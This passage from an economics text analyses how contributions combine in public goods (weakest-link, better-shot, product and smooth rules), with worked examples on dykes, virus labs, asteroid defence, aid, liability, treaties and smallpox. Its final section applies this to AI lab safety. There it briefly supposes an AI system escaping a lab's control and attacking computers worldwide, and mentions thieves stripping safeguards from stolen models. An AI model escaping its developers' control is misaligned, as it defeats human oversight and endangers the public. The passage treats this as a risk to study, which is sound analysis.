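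A good is weaker-link if an extra unit counts most when it comes from the smallest contributor, next most from the second smallest, and so on. A better-shot good has the opposite order, so an extra unit from the largest contributor counts most. Economists have two standard ways of writing down such rules, and the choice between them affects how many equilibria there are.

### Weights on ranked contributions

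For goods between the minimum and the sum, Hirshleifer's weights on ranked contributions get smaller as the contributions get larger. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, from the smallest contribution to the largest. Contributions of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 then produce 1.9 units of the good. An extra unit from the lowest contributor would raise that to 2.3, while an extra unit from the highest would raise it only to 2.0.

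These weights add up to one, so in the standard example five equal contributions of x produce x units, and the efficient level is 6, as on Anarchia. Suppose all five contribute 3, where a unit of the good is worth 9 to each of them. If one gives a little more, he becomes the highest contributor, and his extra contribution has a weight of only 0.1. Each extra unit he gives is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to him but costs him 3. If he gives a little less, he becomes the lowest contributor, and each unit he withdraws has a weight of 0.4. He saves 3 per unit but loses 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so he keeps contributing 3.

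By the same reasoning, every common level between about 1.1 and 3.4 is an equilibrium. This range is narrower than the pure minimum's range of 0 to 6, and it excludes both total collapse and the efficient level of 6. At 6, a contributor who cut back would save 6 per unit and lose only 2.4.

If the weights instead rise from 0.1 for the smallest contribution to 0.4 for the largest, no common level of contribution is an equilibrium. Contributions spread out because anyone who gives more than the others has his contribution weighted more heavily, while anyone who gives less loses little. In equilibrium, one contributor gives about 3.8, two give 1.9 and two give just under 1, and any of the five can take any of these roles.

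### A smooth rule

The other approach does without ranks. Cornes proposed it for public goods in 1993, and Cornes and Hartley later worked out its equilibria. It uses a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that one number, ρ, determines how easily one person's contribution can replace another's:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each β is a fixed weight attached to a particular person, regardless of how their contribution ranks. If each of five people has a weight of one fifth, X is a kind of average of their contributions, and it is the ordinary average when ρ is 1. X moves towards the smallest contribution as ρ falls and towards the largest as ρ rises.

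For ρ = −1, for example, the contributions 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Their mean is 0.517, and its reciprocal is 1.94. The table gives the result for other values of ρ.

| ρ | X from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | X if the lowest contributor adds 1 | X if the highest contributor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −5 | 1.36 | 2.19 | 1.36 |
| −1 | 1.94 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
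| 1 (average) | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 3.69 |
| Towards +∞ (maximum) | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Goods with ρ below 1 are weaker-link, and goods with ρ above 1 are better-shot.

### Why a weaker-link good has one equilibrium

Under the smooth rule, an extra unit from someone who gives x adds (1/5)(X/x)^(1−ρ) to the good. In the standard example, a contributor therefore stops where

(12 − X) × (1/5)(X/x)^(1−ρ) = x

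If ρ is below 1, the left side falls as x rises and the right side rises. The left side falls because extra effort adds less to the good the more a contributor already gives. For any X, only one contribution satisfies the condition, and since X is the same for everyone, all five must give the same amount. X then equals x, and the condition simplifies to (12 − x)/5 = x, so x is 2.

Cornes and Hartley prove that the equilibrium is unique even when people differ in income and tastes, provided that anyone who becomes richer wants more of both the public good and private consumption. When ρ is negative, there is still only one equilibrium with a positive amount of the good, but everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because a single contribution of zero reduces X to zero and no one can raise it by giving alone.

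The five contributors each end up giving 2, a third of the efficient level, whether ρ is 0.5 or −500, even though at −500 the good almost equals the smallest contribution. On Anarchia, where the good is exactly the smallest contribution, they could have stayed at 6. If everyone gives the same amount and one person then gives slightly less, the good falls by the full amount of his cut under the pure minimum, but by only a fifth of it under the smooth rule, because equal contributions count equally. With ρ at −5, a contributor whose four neighbours each give 6 does best to give about 4.4. His neighbours then have reason to give less too, and contributions fall until everyone gives 2.

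Cornes and Hartley use this result to question Hirshleifer's choice of the highest weakest-link equilibrium. If a weakest-link good is the limit of a series of weaker-link goods, the natural prediction is the limit of those goods' equilibria. In a group of identical people, this limit is below the highest equilibrium whenever people keep anything for private spending, and it falls as the group grows. In their example, each person has an income of 12 and cares equally about private spending and the good. With five people, the highest equilibrium is 6 and the limit is 2. With ten people, the limit is about 1.1.

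The argument fits the Texas experiments well. If the rule there had been smooth, one player's extra unit of effort, which cost 10 cents, would have been worth 20 cents divided by the size of the group. It would have been worth just over a cent in a group of fifteen, where effort collapsed, and exactly 10 cents in a pair, where it usually didn't. But groups of six in Copenhagen often reached the highest effort level, although a unit would have been worth only about 3 cents. Since the players faced a true minimum, the fit may have more to do with players in larger groups doubting that everyone else will make the effort than with any smoothness in the rule.

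In practice, voluntary provision of real goods depends on how finely people can adjust their contributions and how soon others notice. An owner who lowers his dyke by a few inches and sees no difference in his risk will be tempted to lower it again.

### Why a better-shot good can have several

When ρ is above 1, each unit a contributor gives adds more to the good than the one before. His first units add almost nothing if someone else is giving a lot, so he tends to give either nothing or a substantial amount. Cornes and Hartley find that each player has a threshold for free riding, as with a best-shot good.

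Suppose two people each have an income of 15, ρ is 1.5, and each person's payoff is the square of his private spending multiplied by the amount of the good. There are three equilibria. In one, both people contribute 3, which produces 4.8 units and gives each a payoff of 686. In the other two, one person contributes 5 and the other contributes nothing, which produces 5 units and gives the contributor a payoff of 500 and the free rider 1,125.

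One contributor provides more of the good than two do together, although total spending is lower. Cornes and Hartley show that this holds generally for preferences of this kind when ρ is high enough. If a group of people can be the contributors in an equilibrium, so can any smaller group drawn from it, and the smaller group provides more of the good, which benefits everyone outside it.

As ρ rises further, the equilibria with several contributors disappear. Once ρ passes some finite value, the remaining equilibria are exactly those of the best-shot game, except when someone is indifferent between providing the good and free riding. The best-shot analysis therefore also applies to goods for which the second-largest contribution still adds a little.

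A better-shot good can still have a single equilibrium, because rising costs favour dividing the work. In the standard example with every weight set to one, ρ = 1 gives the ordinary sum and a voluntary level of 10. At ρ = 1.5 there is only one equilibrium, in which all five contribute and produce about 7.6 units. The reward for concentrating effort outweighs its rising cost only when ρ passes 2. Any one of the five can then provide 6 units while the rest give nothing.

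### When contributions come in lumps

These results assume that people can contribute any amount. Arce and Sandler instead let two countries contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. The table gives the benefit to each country before costs in their three cases.

| The two contributions | Weaker-link, slowly falling returns | Weaker-link, quickly falling returns | Better-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
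| 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The weaker-link good with slowly falling returns has seven equilibria, including ones where both countries contribute fully, neither contributes, or one gives 1 unit while the other free rides. These multiple equilibria arise from ties and do not contradict the uniqueness result. The benefit of a unit often exactly equals its cost of 2, so a country is indifferent between contributing it and not. If the cost were 1.9, the only equilibrium would be for both countries to give 2 units, while at 2.1 it would be for neither to give anything.

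The other weaker-link case is a more serious exception. In each of its two equilibria, one country gives 1 unit and the other gives nothing, as with a best-shot good. The contributor nets 1 and the other country nets 3, although both would net 4 if each gave 2 units. Once one country has given a unit, the other's first unit adds only 1 to its own benefit and its second adds 2.5, so giving one unit isn't worth the cost and giving two falls just short. A weaker-link rule therefore doesn't guarantee that contributors will match each other, because the outcome also depends on how much benefit each additional unit brings.

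In the better-shot case, one country gives 2 units and the other gives either nothing or 1. The second country nets 7 either way, but giving 1 raises the provider's net gain from 3 to 5. Arce and Sandler call this easy riding. Under the pure maximum, the same unit would benefit neither country.

### When every contributor must avoid failure

Many goods that look like weakest-link goods depend on chance. Suppose five laboratories each keep samples of an eradicated virus, and an escape from any of them starts an epidemic. One careless laboratory can ruin everyone's safety, as the lowest dyke can. But if accidents happen independently, the chance that all five laboratories avoid one is the product of their separate chances rather than the smallest of them.

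Let each laboratory value success at 100. An effort of x costs x and leaves a risk of failure of e^(−x), so an effort of 3 leaves a risk of 5 per cent and an effort of 4.6 leaves 1 per cent. A little more effort by one laboratory lowers its own risk by e^(−x) per unit, which matters only if the other four succeed. When all five are equally careful, each stops where

100 × e^(−x) × (1 − e^(−x))⁴ = 1

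The solution is an effort of about 4.56. Each laboratory then has a 1.04 per cent risk of failure, and the chance that at least one fails is 5.1 per cent.

For the group, the same effort is worth five times as much, because all five laboratories benefit:

500 × e^(−x) × (1 − e^(−x))⁴ = 1

Effort now rises to about 6.2, each laboratory's risk falls to 0.2 per cent, and the joint risk falls to 1.0 per cent. Each laboratory would net 92.8 instead of 90.3.

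Under a true minimum, as in Varian's weakest-link model, the chance of success depends only on the lowest effort. In the highest equilibrium, each contributor stops at an effort of 4.6, where 100e^(−x) = 1 and the joint risk is 1 per cent. This outcome is also efficient, as on Anarchia, because the five contributors can reduce the risk only if they all do more.

Under the product rule, any of the five laboratories can reduce the joint risk alone, even the most careful one. It bears the whole cost and shares the gain with the other four, as it would if contributions added up. When the separate risks are small, the joint risk is roughly their sum. Five risks of 1.04 per cent give slightly less than 5.2 per cent, because two laboratories may fail at once. Safety is then close to a summation good, so underprovision returns.

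This free riding is unusual because no laboratory relaxes on account of the others being careful. If anything, each takes slightly more care when the others do, because its care is wasted if another laboratory fails. Suppose one laboratory becomes so careless that it has an even chance of an accident. The other four let their own risks rise from about 1 per cent to 2.1 per cent. Under the minimum rule, they would match the careless laboratory's effort, cutting their own from as much as 4.6 to 0.7.

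In another equilibrium, nobody makes any effort, because one laboratory's precautions achieve nothing if the other laboratories are certain to have an accident. The tipping point between the two equilibria is an effort of about 0.43. Effort rises to the cautious equilibrium if everyone expects more than that from the others, and falls to zero if everyone expects less. On Anarchia, by contrast, a group can stop at any level in the range.

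Larger groups fare worse, although the efficient joint risk hardly changes.

| Number of contributors | Risk each leaves | Joint risk, cautious equilibrium | Joint risk, efficient plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 22.7% | 1.0% |

With 38 contributors, the cautious equilibrium disappears. So many others might fail that no one finds it worthwhile to take enough care, and the only equilibrium left is one in which no one makes any effort. An efficient plan would still give each contributor a net gain of about 91.

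Accidents are rarely completely independent. When a storm tests every dyke at once, the lowest one floods first, so the minimum rule fits. When people make mistakes independently, the product rule fits, because the chance that nobody causes an accident is the product of each person's chance of avoiding one. A flaw in equipment that all the laboratories buy from the same supplier lies in between, because it may cause them to fail together.

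### When one success is enough

Chance has the opposite effect on best-shot goods. Suppose five teams could each look for a cure, and one success would serve everybody. Each team values a cure at 100, an attempt costs 15, and each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of success.

The first attempt is worth 20 to the team that makes it, so it goes ahead. A second attempt matters only if the first fails, so it is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16, which still covers its cost. A third would be worth only 12.8, which is less than it costs. So two teams try, and the chance of a cure is 36 per cent.

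Each attempt is worth five times as much to the group as to the team that makes it. Even the fifth attempt, which matters only if the other four fail, adds 8.2 percentage points to the chance of a cure. That increase is worth 41 to the five teams together, while the attempt costs 15. All five should try, which would raise the chance of success to 67 per cent and the group's total net gain from 150 to 261.

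Under the pure maximum, a second provider only duplicates the work of the first. Here the third, fourth and fifth attempts are insurance against the failure of the others. The four teams that did not find the cure were not wasteful, because nobody knew in advance which team would succeed.

The argument assumes that the teams try different ideas. If all five would follow the same idea and succeed or fail together, five attempts have the same 20 per cent chance of success as one. Only one team would then try, which is efficient. An outsider who counts teams that share a method will therefore overestimate the group's chance of success.

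More beneficiaries don't lead to more attempts. With ten teams, a third attempt is still worth only 12.8 to whoever makes it, so only two teams try, although ten attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of success. It is also unclear which two will try. If five identical teams can't communicate, there is an equilibrium in which each tries with a probability of about 35 per cent. The expected benefit of an attempt to the team making it then equals its cost, because there is a 75 per cent chance that the other four will produce nothing. The overall chance of a cure is 30 per cent, lower than if two teams had agreed to go ahead. As in the volunteer's dilemma, some of the loss arises because the teams don't know who else will act.

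### An adversary who looks for the weakest point

An attacker, unlike an accident, can choose a target. Suppose five owners each guard one gate of a city, with the same values and costs as the laboratories, and an attacker will try one gate. If he picks at random, the city's risk is the average of the five gates' risks. Lowering the risk at one gate lowers the city's risk by only a fifth as much, so each owner stops adding protection when his gate has a 5 per cent chance of giving way. The efficient figure is 1 per cent.

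If the attacker inspects the gates and picks the easiest, only the weakest gate affects the risk, and the good is again a true minimum. The owners can then sustain a risk of 1 per cent, because an owner who slackens draws the attack to his own gate and bears the loss himself. The city may therefore be safer against an informed attacker than an uninformed one, but it may also be much less safe, because the minimum rule allows the owners to settle at any lower level of care, including no guard at all. If the attacker can try all five gates, with an independent chance at each, the product rule applies again.

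How much the attacker can see therefore matters. In *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden (2025) analyse an attacker who cannot observe the defence before committing himself. He and a defender divide several types of resource among contests. To win a contest, the defender must at least match the attacker in every type, while the attacker needs to exceed the defender in only one. Their example is a network that needs separate protection against malware, denial-of-service attacks and social engineering (deceiving people instead of machines).

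With one type of resource and equal budgets, each side can expect half the total value. With three types and equal budgets, the defender's share falls to a sixth, and he needs three times the attacker's budget in every type to get back to half. The defender's share still depends on all the types, not just the scarcest. Suppose there are two types, the attacker has one unit of each, and the defender has one unit of the first and four of the second. The defender can expect 40 per cent. Another unit of the scarce type would raise that to 62.5 per cent, and another unit of the plentiful type would raise it to about 42. The plentiful type still helps because the attacker has to guess where the defence is weak. The good is therefore weaker-link, and would be weakest-link only if the attacker could see the weak point.

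Varian considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. If the defender's cost relative to his stake is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the defender's relative cost is higher, he has to make his maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Varian treats only one defender, but an attacker who could choose among several would presumably target the one with the least to lose relative to his costs. That person also sets the level of a weakest-link good when there is no attacker.

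### How to tell which rule applies

Hirshleifer associated the weakest-link rule with situations where each individual has a veto over the total. But a veto alone doesn't identify the rule, because under the product rule a laboratory that takes no precautions also reduces the total to zero.

- If someone who is already above the lowest contributor does more, does anybody benefit? If not, the good is weakest-link. If they benefit, but less than they would from the lowest contributor's extra effort, it is weaker-link.
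- If someone below the highest contributor does more, does anybody benefit? If not, the good is best-shot. If they benefit a little, it is better-shot.
- Do failures, or successes, have a common cause? Independent ones make every contributor's effort count, while shared ones push the good towards the minimum or the maximum.
- Does an adversary choose where to strike, and can he compare the targets first?
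- Can a contributor protect itself separately, or can the group drop its weakest member? If either is cheap, as Brooks argued about the island's dykes, the lowest contribution no longer binds everyone.

The way contributions combine can differ even for the same people and the same building. Suppose five laboratories hold the same virus, and each relies on locks and safety drills to keep it in. Accidents at the laboratories are mostly independent, so better drills at even the most careful one make everybody safer. But a thief who wants a sample and knows how each laboratory guards its freezers will go to the one with the worst locks, and a new lock anywhere else won't stop him.

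## What raises provision under each rule

Money can raise provision under either rule, but the composition function determines who should get it and on what conditions. Under the weakest-link rule, a donor who can pay for one new lock should give it to the laboratory with the worst locks, because that is where a thief will go. The search for a cure is a best-shot good, so a donor who can pay for one more attempt should usually back the team most likely to succeed.

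### Paying the weakest contributor

On Anarchia, an owner whose costs are triple his neighbours' keeps the dyke at a height of 3, although the efficient height is 5. He nets 18, and each of his four neighbours nets 27.

Now let the other four pay 8/15 of the fifth owner's cost. He pays the remaining 7/15, so a little more height costs him 7/15 × 3x, or 1.4x, per unit. He stops where

12 − x = 1.4x

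which is at a height of 5. His stretch of dyke costs 37.5 in all. He pays 17.5 of this and the others pay 5 each, and all five owners then net 30.

The arrangement also ends any disagreement about the height. Each of the four pays for his own stretch and 2/15 of the fifth owner's, so each extra unit of height costs him x + 2/15 × 3x = 1.4x. The fifth owner pays the same, so all five want a height of 5.

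Each of the four still gains by refusing to pay if the other three pay. If one refuses, the fifth owner's subsidy falls to 6/15 of his cost and he stops at about 4.3, but the one who refused nets 33.1 instead of 30. If each of the four decides separately what share to offer, none of them offers anything, because a lone payer only breaks even on the first small share and loses on anything larger.

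One problem with paying a share of the whole cost is that some of the money goes to the first 3 units, which the fifth owner would build anyway. Paying only for the extra height achieves more for the same money. Going from 3 units to 4 would cost the fifth owner a net 2 and bring each of the other four 5. One of them could therefore offer him 2.5 to do it, and both would gain. The other three would gain 5 each without paying.

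Barbieri and Malueg (2019) find in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* that lowering one contributor's likely costs benefits all contributors, even when nobody knows anyone else's costs.

### Money or help in kind

Giving the fifth owner cash without conditions would not raise the dyke. If his neighbours gave him 20, his marginal benefit from height would still be 12 − x and his marginal cost 3x, so he would stay at 3 and keep the money. This is because nobody's benefits or costs in the standard example depend on wealth. Cash can raise provision where richer contributors want more of the good.

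Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, analyse a rich country and a poor one. In a simple case of their model, the rich country has wealth of 9 and the poor country has 3. Each country's payoff is its private spending multiplied by the amount of the good, so each will spend up to half its wealth on the good. The poor country stops at 1.5 and the rich country matches it. The rich country's payoff is then 11.25 and the poor country's is 2.25.

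If the rich country gives the poor one a unit of money, the poor country has 4 and spends 2 on the good. The rich country matches that and keeps 6. The rich country's payoff rises to 12 and the poor country's to 4, so the rich country gains from its own gift. It would not gain if the poor country already had more than a third of their combined wealth.

Giving the unit in kind, by paying directly for some of the good in the poor country, leads to the same result, because the poor country cuts its own spending on the good from 1.5 to 1 and keeps the difference. Economists call this neutrality. It fails when the recipient is so poor that it has little spending of its own to cut. If the countries have wealth of 10 and 2, the best cash gift leads to payoffs of 12 and 4. If the rich country instead pays for 2.5 units in each country, the poor country spends nothing on the good and the payoffs are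 12.5 and 5.

Vicary and Sandler (2002) reached a result more favourable to cash. As Lei and colleagues summarise it, donor and recipient can both be better off with cash than with help in kind when they are equally good at producing the public good. According to Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, the gains from cash are larger still if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply than the donor.

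Lei and colleagues tested neutrality with 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each pair of students shared 10 units of wealth, split either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75, and played 30 rounds together. Cash aid led to more of the good when inequality was small, and aid in kind led to more when it was large, although the payoffs implied that both should produce the same outcome at either level of inequality. When rich players could choose, they preferred to give in kind at both levels, even though this was not always in their interest. Perhaps they did not trust their partners to spend cash on the good.

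### Minimum standards

The owners on Anarchia could also agree on a minimum height and punish anyone who builds lower. If all five have ordinary costs, a minimum of 6 makes no owner spend more than he would willingly spend if he knew the others would build that high too. It only removes each owner's fear that a neighbour will stop short. The same fear made coordination fail in the large groups in the Texas experiments.

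An owner with triple costs would lose 8 under a minimum standard of 5, so he will vote against it, or ignore it if he can, unless the others pay him at least 8. They can afford to pay up to 32. Cash works as compensation here, although it failed as a gift, because the standard obliges him to build.

A uniform minimum is a poor idea for a best-shot good. If a treaty required each of the five countries in the asteroid example to build a system of 6 units, four would be duplicates, and the group's net gain would fall from 252 to 180.

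### Promises to match

A binding standard needs someone to set and enforce it. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, propose that contributors instead make binding public commitments to match the lowest contribution among the others. They would make these commitments through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold a deposit and spend it by rules nobody can later change. Each contributor deposits the most it might give and specifies how its contribution depends on the others'. A coordinating program then looks for contributions consistent with all of these rules.

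The commitment is safe to make because it never obliges an owner to give more than the least generous of the others. If all five owners commit to match up to a height of 6, then 6 each is consistent with their rules, but so is every lower common height, including zero. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that people judge a set of commitments by the consistent outcome they like best, and their result relies heavily on this assumption. In practice, the program could be written to start from everyone's maximum and reduce contributions only as far as the rules require, which would lead to 6.

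They also prove a stronger result for games in which effort brings in little relative to its cost. No rule does better than matching the lowest, provided the others' commitments never fall when contributions rise. In a game with a maximum contribution of 6, this result requires each unit of effort to bring in less than 1.2 times its cost when everyone matches. In the Texas game, each unit brought in twice its cost, and several rules would have done equally well.

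For summation goods, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the average of the others' contributions, rounded down to prevent cheating. If four people give 6 and the fifth gives 5, each of the four sees an average of 5.75. If they rounded up, they would keep giving 6 despite the fifth's lower contribution. Rounding down lowers everyone's contribution, and the group eventually loses more than the fifth saved.

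Promises to match cannot solve the problem of unequal costs. The owner with triple costs will promise to match only up to a height of 3, so the group will stop at 3.

### Sharing the cost of a best shot

One country in the asteroid example provides 6 units and nets 36, while the four free riders net 54 each. If the free riders pay four fifths of its cost, a little more of the good costs the provider only x/5 per unit, and it stops where

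12 − x = x/5

which is at the efficient level of 10. The system costs 50, so each country pays 10 and nets 60.

Everyone gains, and because each of the five countries pays a fifth of the cost, they all want the same amount. They can disagree only about how to divide the cost. Each of the four free riders would be better off at the higher level if it paid less than 16, and the provider would be better off if it paid less than 34. Together they would be willing to pay up to 98 for a system that costs 50, leaving 48 to bargain over. A free rider can point out that it already gets 54 without paying anything. If nobody has started building yet, every country can claim the role of free rider.

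A country that refuses to pay is better off if the rest go ahead. With only three countries helping, the provider stops at about 8.6 units, and the country that refused nets 66 instead of 60.

On Anarchia, the money must go to the fifth owner, but countries funding a best-shot good can pay whichever of them can do the work most cheaply. A rich country that is bad at building rockets can therefore contribute money instead.

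### Liability

Courts can change what contributors do without collecting money from them in advance. Under strict liability, the party the law holds responsible for an accident pays for the harm, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, that party pays only if it took less care than the law required. Varian asks which rule leads two people who look after the same system to take the efficient amount of care.

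For summation goods, Varian recommends placing strict liability on the person who can prevent failures at the lowest cost, known in legal economics as the least-cost avoider. Suppose a system is worth 100 to each of two firms, and its risk of failure is e^(−x), where x is the firms' total effort. A unit of effort costs the first firm 1 and the second 3. Without liability, the first firm stops at an effort of 4.6, which leaves a 1 per cent risk, because it ignores the second firm's loss. If it has to pay the second firm 100 whenever the system fails, a failure costs it 200 in all, so it raises its effort to the efficient level of 5.3, which halves the risk.

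The second firm now has its 100 whether or not the system works, so it makes no effort. That is efficient under summation, because the first firm can do the same work at a third of the cost. Under the weakest-link rule, the system's reliability would depend on the second firm's effort, which is zero, so the first firm's care would achieve nothing.

A weakest-link good therefore needs a negligence rule. In the same example, effort now reduces the risk only if both firms make it, at a combined cost of 4 per unit. The efficient level satisfies 200e^(−x) = 4, which gives an effort of about 3.9 and a risk of 2 per cent. If the court requires that level, a firm that does less has to pay for the other's loss as well as bear its own. A little more effort would then save it at least 4 per unit, more than it costs either firm, so both meet the standard. Neither exceeds it, because extra effort by one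 firm alone would not reduce the risk.

A legal standard gives everyone the same level to aim for, but Varian warns that lower equilibria can persist. He may be too pessimistic if the careless party pays damages to the careful one. If neither firm makes any effort, either could meet the standard for less than 12 and recover its loss of 100 from the other.

The negligence rule works for summation goods too, and Varian argues that it works however efforts combine. But it requires the court to determine how much care is efficient, whereas under strict liability the court needs to know only who can prevent failures most cheaply and how much harm a failure does. However, if compensation under strict liability is too generous, people may want to be injured, and Varian expects a system failure to bring many plaintiffs, each seeking as much as possible.

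### Agreements between states

Usually no court can make states contribute, so an agreement works only if they want to keep it. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, sorted the goods states share into five kinds in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

| Kind of good | Example | What states have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | What to do and who pays |
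| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | A minimum for everyone, and help for those who cannot reach it |
| Aggregate effort | Limiting climate change | How much each state does |
| Mutual restraint | Not testing nuclear weapons | What no state may do |
| Coordination | Measuring time | Which standard to use |

The first three correspond to the best-shot, weakest-link and summation rules. Mutual restraint is different because states must refrain from an action instead of paying for one, so sharing the cost matters less than making sure nobody cheats. A coordination standard needs little enforcement, since a country that keeps its own time, for example, mostly inconveniences itself.

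Many treaties ask for little more than states would do anyway. Arce and Sandler cite the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which required European states to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980 levels. On average, these states had made two-thirds of the cut before the treaty was drafted.

Arce and Sandler suggest that a leader or an international body could improve outcomes by privately telling each country what to contribute. In their weaker-link game with quickly falling returns, one country nets 1 while the other free rides and nets 3. A mediator could instead choose at random, with equal chances, among three plans: both countries give their maximum of 2 units, the first gives 2 and the second gives 1, or the first gives 1 and the second gives 2. Each country learns only its own part and can expect to net about 3.7.

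A country that the mediator asks for 1 unit knows that the other will give 2, so its best choice is to give 1. A country asked for 2 does not know whether the other will give 1 or 2. Its expected payoff is 3.25 whether it gives 2, 1 or nothing, so it is willing to comply, but would stop if the cost per unit were slightly higher. The example shows that uncertainty can help states cooperate, but real states would probably need a stronger reason to comply.

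Peacekeeping is a more practical case, because states can agree in advance that whoever is closest to a crisis will lead the response, as Australia might in the Pacific and NATO's members in Europe. When they make the agreement, they don't know where the next crisis will be or, therefore, which of them will pay for the response.

Arce and Sandler regard peacekeeping as a better-shot good, which means that not everyone has to take part. In their three-country example, the countries net a total of 22 if two contribute fully and the third gives nothing, but 21 if all three contribute fully. Arce and Sandler therefore recommend small clubs for better-shot goods but not for weaker-link ones.

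### When a weakest-link treaty holds

Caparrós and Finus ask which treaties are stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Members choose the level that is best for them jointly. Caparrós and Finus assume that everyone then settles at the highest equilibrium, so identical countries do not need a treaty. The experiments suggest that large groups may need one anyway to reach that equilibrium.

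Unequal countries do need a treaty, but no treaty that raises provision is stable without payments between countries. Such a treaty would have to include the least willing country, which would do better by leaving. On Anarchia, the fifth owner nets 10 at a height of 5 and 18 if he leaves. Caparrós and Finus prove that, with payments, at least one stable treaty raises provision and leaves every country better off.

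On Anarchia, the only stable treaties that raise the dyke are between the fifth owner and one of the others. The pair builds to 4, which raises its combined net gain from 45 to 48, and the other three owners match that height without paying anything. If a second ordinary owner joined, the height would rise to 4.5 and the three members would net 81 in total. But they would need 82 to keep all three in, because each ordinary owner could get 32 by leaving and the fifth could get 18. The agreement that gives all five owners 30 each is even less stable, so it needs outside enforcement or a lot of trust.

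Other kinds of inequality make treaties easier to keep. If four owners have triple costs and only one has ordinary costs, a treaty among all five is stable. None of the high-cost owners can free ride, because if any of them leaves, the height falls back to 3. The low-cost owner has to compensate them only slightly for building higher. But the treaty raises the height only from 3 to 3.3 and the group's total net gain from 99 to 100. Caparrós and Finus find a similar pattern more generally. Treaties are most stable when one country wants far more of the good than the rest and none wants far less, but these also tend to be the cases with the least to gain.

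### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication depended on a best-shot good and a weakest-link good. The vaccine was the best-shot good, because one vaccine could protect people everywhere, whoever developed it. In *Control and Eradication*, Miller, Barrett and Henderson quote the vaccine's pioneer, Edward Jenner, predicting in 1801 that vaccination would annihilate the disease. Delivery was the weakest-link good, because the vaccine had to reach every country where smallpox survived, which took until the late 1970s.

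The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, according to *The cost of disease eradication. Smallpox and bovine tuberculosis* (1999). Foreign donors paid roughly a third of this and the countries that still had smallpox paid the rest. The Soviet Union supplied much of the donated vaccine.

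*The cost of disease eradication* attributes the eradication of smallpox partly to the disease itself. Smallpox made people visibly ill, had no symptomless carriers and did not survive in animals. Health workers could therefore find the remaining cases, and once the last chain of human infection ended, the disease was gone. Until then, one infected country could keep the whole world at risk.

The last country with a disease has too little incentive to eliminate it, for the same reason as the owner with triple costs. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* quotes Barrett's observation that the last country to eliminate a disease eradicates it for the whole world but considers only its own benefit. A poor country with other urgent health problems might reasonably give smallpox low priority.

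Eradication was easier than building the dyke in that a country risked little by going first. Vaccination protected its people even if its neighbours did nothing, whereas an owner who builds to 6 wastes most of his money if a neighbour builds to 2.

In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett argues that, in theory, free riding should not have threatened the campaign, because countries had good reason to eliminate the disease at home and richer countries had good reason to help those that lacked the capacity. The world's benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1, so a country with just 1 per cent of the benefits could have paid the entire bill and received more than four times what it spent.

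Yet the campaign struggled to raise money. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises two of Barrett's reasons: each rich country expected another to pay if it held back, and no strong lobby pressed governments to contribute. The first reason is familiar from best-shot goods, since any of several rich countries could have covered the cost and each preferred that another did. Eradication required success in every infected country, but the money could come from anyone, so the free riding that Hirshleifer thought mild under the weakest-link rule reappeared among the donors.

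## One AI lab's lapse: how far safety is a weakest-link good

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, may share a common hazard, a risk that harms all of them whichever one causes the failure. If a system escapes one lab's control and attacks computers around the world, the other labs' precautions do nothing to stop it. This resembles Anarchia, where the sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. But labs also compete, so one that skips some of its safety tests may release its product first and win customers from the others, whereas a landowner in Anarchia takes nothing from his neighbours by building a low dyke.

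For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. This competition between developers was among the five rated most severe. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, at 16.6 per cent if companies and governments carried on as before, and at no more than 10 per cent with practical countermeasures. These figures are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that the experts thought much of the danger avoidable.

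### How one lab's lapse reaches the others

Accidents fit the product rule best, as they did for the laboratories that store a virus, because AI labs mostly make mistakes independently. The fit would be looser if they all relied on the same safety method and it stopped working on more capable models, because the joint risk would then be closer to that of the worst lab.

Theft is closer to a true minimum. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them may be able to remove the safeguards and use the model anywhere. If any lab's model would do, he will go to the lab with the weakest security, like the thief who wants a virus sample. If some models are worth more to him than others, the weakest link is the lab whose security is poorest relative to the value of its model. Suppose he values the leading model at 100 and a weaker lab's model at 40, and has a 5 per cent chance of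 stealing the first and a 10 per cent chance of stealing the second. His expected gain is 5 from attacking the leader and 4 from attacking the weaker lab, so he attacks the leader, although its security is twice as good.

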